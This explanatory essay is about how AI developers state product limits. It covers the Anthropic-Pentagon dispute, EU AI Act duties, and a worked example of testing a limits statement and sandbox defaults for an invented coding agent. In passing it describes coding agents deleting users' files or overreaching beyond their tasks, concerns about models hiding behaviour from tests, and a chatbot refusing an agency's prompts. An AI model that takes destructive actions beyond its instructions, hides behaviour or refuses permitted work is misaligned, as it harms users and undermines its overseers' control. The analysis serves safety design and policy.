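The objection to mass domestic surveillance was mainly that AI would do it well. The US government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei considered this incompatible with democratic values. Better test results would not remove that objection, though a stricter privacy law would make the contract term unnecessary.

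A deployer who doubts a reliability limit can ask for the test results or run its own tests, but testing can't settle a disagreement over an ethical limit, so the deployer has to accept the limit, negotiate or find another supplier. An ethical limit fits none of the four kinds of limit set out for the file-tidying agent, because it would apply even if the product worked perfectly.

Anthropic did not fully separate the two reasons. In emails to the department, Amodei used Claude's training and testing as an argument against both uses, and Anthropic believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His public statement gives no error rate for weapons or level of reliability at which Anthropic would lift the limit. A published threshold would have helped outsiders see the weapons limit as an engineering judgement. Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's whole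 position as "Silicon Valley ideology".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. "Supply chain risk" is a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

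The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) describe the second ruling.

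| | Trial court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department won by two votes to one |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to models in use, and nobody disputed this | The department "reasonably feared" that it might change Claude's design |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, which was a reasonable ground |

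The rulings conflict less on the technical facts than they seem to. Anthropic could not change a model that was already in use, but it could in theory train the next one to behave differently. Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, noted that the department and its contractors test each model before using it, and that the department had not explained why those tests would miss such a change. But a clean test does not rule out hidden behaviour, so the department's worry was not absurd. Lin made a stronger point when she asked why officials had kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the designation, one of them emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

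The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed the "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

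By then the department had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that it stopped by early October and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The change took about two months longer than planned because so many systems relied on Claude. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, a major military software supplier, saw no operational impact.

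### When the deployer is stronger than the developer

Anthropic's limit held in that the department does not use Claude for autonomous weapons, because it does not use Claude at all. But Amodei had said frontier AI systems in general were too unreliable for such weapons, which would include the models that replaced Claude. If he was right, the refusal made nobody safer unless the other developers insist on similar limits or the department keeps to its own statement. The refusal did keep Anthropic from supplying a product for a use it considered unsafe, which is a good reason to refuse even if a competitor then takes the contract.

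A contract lets a developer withhold its product, but that threat is weak against a customer with other suppliers. This customer could also retaliate. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. A smaller developer in that position might well delete the limit or never write it down.

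The department also had a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), an advocacy group that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier who can put conditions on access creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can hardly wait for a supplier to answer. Claude had also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this.

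Safety engineers would rather build a limit into a product than rely on words, but the department feared built-in limits. The appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. A developer that enforced its weapons limit in software might therefore look more dangerous to such a customer than one that only wrote the limit down. The two sides could compromise by agreeing on the enforced limits in advance and letting the customer test them, so that nobody discovers them during an operation. The department would still have had to accept that some uses were prohibited.

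Few deployers have this much power. A hospital that dislikes a contract term can change suppliers, but it cannot order other companies to stop dealing with its former supplier. Courts can also bind a public body to limits, as in the Detroit settlement on face recognition.

### How the EU AI Act turns a limit into a duty

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. But the AI Act would not have settled it, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does cover the civilian uses that concern most deployers, and it puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under the Act, a developer who puts a system on the market is called a "provider".

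Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

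A provider who knows that its system makes more mistakes in Portuguese would therefore have to disclose that. But the article doesn't explicitly require the provider to list uses it never tested, so the deployer has to infer those from the intended purpose.

Article 26 requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. US law, by contrast, lets doctors depart from a drug's label. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because an engineer who understands a limit may not control the setting it concerns. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

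Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. This covers the AI equivalent of some off-label use. The original provider's sales material helps determine the intended purpose, much as it does for US drugs, so a developer cannot safely advertise a chatbot for hiring and then exclude hiring in the small print.

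Article 53 applies one step earlier, to the makers of general-purpose models. They must give firms that build products on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, and information about the training data. It does not list test results or known failures, so a developer could fill in every item and reveal little about where the model fails, although the general duty in Article 53 requires more.

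The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It includes a standard documentation form, and companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to answering justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Duty or power | Date it applies from |
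|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The European Commission's power to fine makers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (Articles 13, 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for AI that is part of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

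### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a transport company pays for a general chatbot that its developer offers for writing and research. The personnel manager decides to use it on 400 job applications. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act would work like this:

1. For writing and research, the chatbot is not high-risk, and the company is an ordinary deployer.
2. The manager sets up the chatbot to score every application and pass her the best 50. The Act lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. It has an exception for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, which scoring applicants will normally involve.
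3. The company has changed the chatbot's purpose and now counts as the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, test accuracy, write the technical documentation and instructions, run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database.
4. The company is still the deployer as well. It must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.
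5. The company asks the chatbot's developer for help. Under Article 25 the developer has to supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

The third step would be very hard for this company. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the chatbot shortlists 28 men (14%) and 22 women (11%). With only 200 people in each group, chance could easily produce such a gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the company would need about 1,900 men and 1,900 women.

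A sensible company would probably give up the idea and buy a tool built for hiring, whose provider has already done this work. That seems to be the Act's aim. A less careful manager might paste the applications into a chat window and tell nobody, and a regulator would be unlikely to notice. It is also debatable whether just typing a request legally changes the system's purpose.

In December 2026 the company has none of these duties under the Act, although EU laws on data protection and discrimination already apply. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives the company a perverse incentive to put its system into use before the rules start, because it could then avoid much of the burden.

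### Defensive text and missing evidence

Legal duties can encourage the defensive writing that fills drug labels. The exemption in the last step of the example gives every chatbot developer a reason to prohibit all high-risk uses, whether or not it has tested any of them, because a one-sentence prohibition frees it from having to help companies that repurpose its product. The transport company cannot tell from that sentence whether the chatbot is bad at ranking applicants or the developer just wants to avoid the work.

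Article 13 has a related problem because it requires instructions to be both concise and complete, and a provider who fears a fine for leaving something out will probably write too much. The information must also be clear and comprehensible, so a regulator could object to 80 pages of caveats. But no authority reviews a hiring system's instructions in advance the way the FDA reviews a drug label, because the provider does the conformity assessment itself.

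Article 26 does not apply yet, so nobody can measure whether deployers comply with it. The nearest precedent is EU law on medical devices, which requires a statement of intended use. Most of the statements that van Leeuwen and her colleagues checked were incomplete, so a legal duty to state limits evidently does not guarantee that they are stated well.

Makers of general-purpose models have had to give their business customers documentation since August 2025, but they do not have to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check its quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the documentation form. The companies that did not sign must still comply with Article 53 in some other way.

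A signature shows willingness at most. No published study appears to have examined whether firms that build on these models receive the documents, understand them or change their products as a result. The Commission could start by asking a hundred of these firms for the documents they received and one example of a decision they changed because of them.

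## Writing a limits statement for a coding agent and testing it

Suppose a developer is about to release Joiner 4, an invented coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It completed 600 test runs without a destructive error, which the developer defines as deleting or overwriting anything the user did not tell it to. Every run took place in a sandbox that confined the agent to a copy of one code project and blocked network access. Customers will be able to turn the sandbox off. The developer has to decide what to tell them about doing so and where to say it, and then find out whether they act on it.

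### What 600 clean runs can support

If each run goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 600 clean runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After more than 30 patients without the complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients. For Joiner that is 3/600, again 0.5%.

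The test result is therefore consistent with an average of up to about 10 destructive errors a week (2,000 × 0.005) for a deployer who runs 2,000 similar tasks a week. The developer would need 6,000 clean runs to lower that upper bound to one a week.

Ten errors a week is an upper bound, not a forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them to make further predictions. A deployer who plans for ten errors a week might reject an agent that makes one a year. Winkler and his colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with what the developer knew beforehand. If the developer began by treating every error rate as equally likely, the average estimate after 600 clean runs is 1 in 602, or 3.3 errors a week. Another common starting assumption, also meant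 to be neutral, halves that to 1.7.

Results from an earlier version would change the estimate more. If Joiner 3 made 2 errors in 10,000 similar runs, pooling those runs with the new version's gives 2 errors in 10,600, or about 0.4 errors a week. But pooling is only reasonable if the new version is about as careful as the old one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was less careful than its predecessor.

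The 0.5% ceiling also requires independent events and a constant probability, the two conditions given in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. The 600 runs are not independent if they were 60 tasks repeated ten times each and repeats of a task nearly always end the same way. The evidence is then closer to 60 runs, and the ceiling rises to about 5%, or 100 errors a week.

Turning off the sandbox breaks the other condition, because the probability of a destructive error is no longer the one the developer measured. If Joiner tried to delete the home directory during a test, the sandbox would have stopped it and the run would have counted as clean. On a customer's laptop without a sandbox, the same command would delete the directory. The 600 results therefore set no upper limit on the error rate without a sandbox.

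The developer could count the attempts that the sandbox blocked. If Joiner tried to delete outside files in 9 of the 600 runs, a deployer with 2,000 tasks a week should expect about 30 such attempts each week, and "not tested without a sandbox" would leave out the most important finding. The draft below assumes that the developer checked and found no blocked attempts. This is mildly reassuring, but the test projects had no personal files or live databases nearby that the agent might have tried to delete.

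### A vague draft and a specific one

| Part of the statement | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and conditions | "We have tested Joiner 4 rigorously, and it is safe for professional use." | "In 600 test runs, Joiner 4 never deleted or overwrote anything outside its instructions. Every run used a sandbox with the network off. The true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 200." |
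| Missing evidence | "Performance may vary in other environments." | "We have not tested Joiner 4 without a sandbox or on live databases." |
| What not to do | "Exercise appropriate caution." | "Do not turn off the sandbox on a computer with files you cannot restore. One wrong command could delete everything your account can reach." |
| What to do instead | "Follow security best practice." | "If a task needs another folder, add that folder to the sandbox. If it needs a database, use a copy." |
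| Validity | (nothing) | "These results cover version 4.0 only. We will replace this statement by 30 June 2027." |

The specific claim includes its conditions, as some drug indications do. It also gives the ceiling, because many readers would take "never" in 600 runs to mean never at all. It leaves out the figure of ten errors a week, which would needlessly alarm a customer who runs 50 tasks a week.

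The specific version also separates a missing test from a bad result, which "performance may vary" does not. It names only two untested uses. Running without a sandbox meets both of the FDA's tests for mentioning a gap in a drug label, since there is a reason for concern and people already do it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 most commonly deleted users' files in that situation, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. And Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. (Skipping the prompts isn't quite the same as having no sandbox, but the people who do one probably often do the other.)

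The line on what not to do is narrower than "never turn off the sandbox" because the developer has no evidence that Joiner misbehaves outside one, and the risk may be worth taking on a spare machine that holds nothing important. The line also describes the damage in terms of files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, approval prompts gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

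The statement names an alternative because drug warnings worked best where doctors had something else to prescribe. It also mentions files that the customer cannot restore, which fits what programmers care about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on an agent's requests. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. The researchers recommend that tools make it clearer whether an action can be undone.

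### Where each line should appear

The safety report should contain the whole statement, with the test method and a breakdown of the 600 runs. The sandbox limit also has to appear on the settings screen when someone turns the sandbox off, and again when an account without a sandbox moves to a new version. The line about databases can wait until someone connects a database.

A contract is a good place to set out the duties the two companies owe each other. The developer could promise to send test results with each new version, and the customer could agree that only its administrator may allow work without a sandbox. If the sandbox limit appears only in the contract, probably only the legal department will read it.

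Some limits should hold even if no one reads the statement. Joiner could come with the sandbox on and the network off, and could always ask before deleting a home directory. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex requires approval for any call to an outside tool that the tool's maker has marked as destructive. Joiner could do the same, though this guard fails if the maker left out the mark.

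A sandbox can also make the product more pleasant to use, because the agent asks for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The survey adds that this works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. If a customer gets tired of error messages and adds the whole disk to the sandbox, it protects nothing even though it is still switched on.

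### Checking that readers understand the statement

Before testing behaviour, the developer should check whether people can apply the statement to a case, as drug companies do with labels for non-prescription medicines. The developer could show the statement to programmers and the administrators who choose their settings, then ask them to apply it to cases involving invented colleagues.

| Question | Right answer | Mistake it would reveal |
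|---|---|---|
| Ana wants Joiner to rename functions in her project, with the sandbox on. Did the tests cover this? | Yes | Avoiding a tested use |
| Ben's laptop holds the only copy of his accounts. Should he turn off the sandbox? | No | Missing the main limit |
| Chloe runs 2,000 sandboxed tasks a week. Can she count on having no destructive errors? | No, there could be up to about 10 a week | Taking a clean test for a promise |
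| Dev needs Joiner to edit files in a second folder. What should he do? | Add the folder to the sandbox | Not knowing the alternative |
| Ella has moved to version 5. Do the results cover her? | No | Ignoring the version |

The developer would set the pass mark in advance. It could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 85% for both Ben's and Ana's questions, because a statement that frightened everyone would pass on Ben's questions alone.

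People do sometimes exaggerate the danger they are warned about. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues showed people different versions of the warning a browser displays when someone may be intercepting a connection. They asked what a hacker could see if the user ignored the warning on Facebook's site. About three-quarters chose "all of the above", which included bank statements and documents on the user's computer. On another question, which had two options, fewer than 40% of the people who saw any of the existing versions answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. Interviewers testing Joiner's statement should therefore also ask people for their reasons.

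Judd and McGregor's *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels* proposes judging AI safety labels partly by whether readers reach accurate conclusions in user studies and whether they feel able to make an informed decision. Accuracy should count for much more, since Ben could feel well informed and still lose his accounts.

The developer could also randomly assign half the readers a different version. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in correct answers, it would need about 290 readers per version. It would be more useful to compare the specific draft with and without the sentence about what a wrong command could delete than to compare it with the vague draft. The vague draft would make the test too easy, because nobody can learn about sandboxes from a text that does not mention them.

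### What software warnings have achieved in real use

A statement that passes this test may still not lead anyone to change their settings. When Felt and colleagues wrote a simpler browser warning, the share of people who correctly identified the threat rose from 38% to 49%. But among real users of test versions of Google's Chrome browser, putting the new text in the old design raised the share of warnings that users heeded only from 30.9% to 32.1%. That share rose to 58.3% when the researchers also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced".

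Wording made little difference in another large experiment. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) emailed the owners of thousands of websites with faulty encryption settings, using groups of about 1,000 sites. For the faults where the emails helped, owners who got one were 25% to 56% more likely to fix the problem than owners who got none. In absolute terms, that was only about 10% of sites. They found no significant difference between emails that stressed harm to visitors and those that stressed technical detail, or between general and specific subject lines.

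Much larger effects are possible. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial on 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a legally required privacy setting. Of the owners contacted, 56.6% fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The most successful version was a letter from university lawyers about the legal problem, after which 76.3% of owners fixed the setting, compared with 33.9% after an email from computer scientists about privacy. The two versions differ in sender, medium and content, so the gap does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

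Joiner's developer should not expect results like these. The German site owners faced possible fines, and the fix was easy and free. A fifth of survey respondents had not known that their site was using the Google service, whereas a programmer who turns off a sandbox usually does it on purpose, to get work done.

Enforcement can help when people do not act on a message. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose home devices were infected with malware. The provider quarantined some of them, cutting them off from most of the internet and showing them instructions for cleaning up, and 92% of those infections were gone within two weeks. Email alone had no observable effect compared with no message. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), a similar study of customers with vulnerable servers, 87% of quarantined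 customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got only an email and over half of those who got nothing.

A trial needs a comparison group that receives no message. In the study of infected devices, 58% to 74% of customers who were not notified recovered anyway, probably because this type of infection often disappears when the device restarts. If the provider had emailed everyone and counted the recoveries, it would have credited the email with all of them.

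None of these experiments randomised a default setting in a coding agent, but they suggest that better wording might change what a few per cent of users do, and that a different default might influence many more.

### A trial with four arms

The developer could randomly assign new customers to one of four versions of the setup screen and give every customer the same safety report.

- **Report only.** The screen asks whether to use the sandbox, with neither option selected in advance, and links to the report.
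- **Message.** The screen also states that nobody has tested Joiner without a sandbox, what it could delete, and how to add a folder.
- **Message and acknowledgement.** Customers who decline the sandbox must also tick "I understand that Joiner could delete any file my account can reach".
- **Default.** The sandbox is on unless the customer turns it off. There is no message, so this arm measures the default alone.

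The main outcome is the share of accounts running Joiner without a sandbox after 30 days. The developer can measure this from its own records rather than rely on customers' reports. It should count a sandbox that gives the agent access to the whole disk as no sandbox. Such workarounds are common elsewhere. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, often so broadly that the agent could run almost anything.

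If the tick box reduces unsandboxed use, the extra click alone might be the reason. Felt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such small obstacles made people heed browser warnings 2% to 15% more often. To test whether agreeing to the statement has an effect of its own, the developer would need a fifth arm with an extra click and no statement to agree to.

The trial leaves out existing customers because turning on their sandbox would override a choice they had already made. Its results may not apply to them, since existing users may respond less than new ones, as they did with montelukast.

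The test raises an ethical problem if the developer already believes that the default is safer. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the check on home-directory deletions in all four arms and stopping any arm that does clearly worse than the report alone. Felt and colleagues similarly tested only warnings that they expected to be an improvement, and would have stopped if one had made people less careful.

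### How many accounts the trial needs

Suppose that 30% of accounts in the report-only arm run without a sandbox, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 24%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The standard formula gives:

accounts per arm = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Four arms would need about 3,420 accounts, though this number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

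| Unsandboxed share falls from 30% to | Comparable result | Accounts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8% | Felt and colleagues' new text in the old design | About 22,600 |
| 24% | The planned trial | About 855 |
| 20% | Zeng and colleagues' emails | About 290 |
| 10% | A guess at what a strong default might do | About 60 |

A trial with 855 accounts per arm would easily detect the effect of a strong default, but would probably miss an improvement as small as the one from the new browser text. A developer that finds no significant effect from the message should therefore report the confidence interval rather than conclude that the message does nothing.

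The 30% is an assumption. The closest published figures are Anthropic's 25% and one from The Decoder. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Both figures count sessions rather than accounts, and approvals rather than sandboxes. The developer should measure its own starting point before deciding the size of the trial.

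Making several comparisons requires more accounts. If the developer compares three arms with the report-only arm, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by three, which raises the requirement to about 1,140 accounts per arm. Zeng and colleagues used a refinement, the Holm-Bonferroni method, which tests the strongest of three results at 5% divided by three, the next at 5% divided by two and the weakest at the full 5%, stopping at the first result that fails. Comparing every arm with every other would take six comparisons and, under the simple correction, about 1,320 accounts per arm.

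Colleagues also tend to use the same settings, so ten accounts at one firm provide less information than ten at different firms. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by:

1 + (accounts per firm − 1) × correlation within firms

With ten accounts per firm and a correlation of 0.2 (both figures are invented), the multiplier is 2.8. The single comparison then needs about 2,400 accounts per arm, from 240 firms, and the three comparisons need about 3,200 per arm, from 320 firms. If an administrator chooses one setting for everybody at a firm, the correlation is 1 and each firm counts as a single account.

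The developer should assign everyone at a firm to the same arm of the test, so that programmers who see the message cannot pass it on to colleagues who are not supposed to see it. Maass and colleagues likewise assigned all websites with the same owner to the same arm. Zeng and colleagues could not always tell who ran a site, and acknowledged that an email about one site might have led its owner to fix another in the control group.

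Even a large trial would provide little evidence about actual deletions. If Joiner destroyed something in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the default halved that rate, the developer would need about 470,000 tasks per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sandbox setting is a stand-in for harm, like the cholesterol level in a drug trial. It is a fairly good stand-in for the deletion of a home directory but a poor one for damage inside the project folder.

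### Counting lost use and fading attention

The share of accounts running Joiner without a sandbox can fall even if the message persuades no one to turn the sandbox on. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 accounts would normally run without one. If the message persuades 60 of them to turn it on, the share falls from 30% to 24%. If it instead drives those 60 to a competitor's agent, the share of the original 1,000 also falls to 24%, but those customers may be running the other agent without a sandbox. The developer therefore has to keep every assigned account in the analysis and count separately how many have stopped using Joiner.

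It should also record how many tasks each account completes and how often customers abandon a task after the sandbox blocks it. A fall in sandboxed work on ordinary code projects would be a clear sign of over-avoidance, because the 600 runs covered that use. Customers who quit could answer one question about why they did.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both how much overreach users blocked and how many necessary actions were completed. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some approved or rejected each action. Others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending or deleting, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach,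 while the completion of necessary actions stayed high in every group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Joiner's developer should probably not offer "ask me every time" as the alternative to a sandbox.

People also approve requests more carelessly as the prompts repeat. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and 13.6% of them blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check. But *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among people reviewing code that agents had written. Of the reviewers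 whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving.

People seem to keep heeding messages they rarely see. After Chrome adopted the new browser warning, users heeded 62% of the warnings in the first weeks and 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one a month. Joiner's message should therefore appear when a customer turns off the sandbox or changes version, rather than at the start of every session.

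To measure habituation, the developer could record how long customers keep the message on screen the first, second and fifth time they see it, and how often they then go back to the sandbox. It should also repeat the main count after 90 days, because Claude Code's users approve more sessions in full as they gain experience. An effect visible after 30 days could be gone by then.
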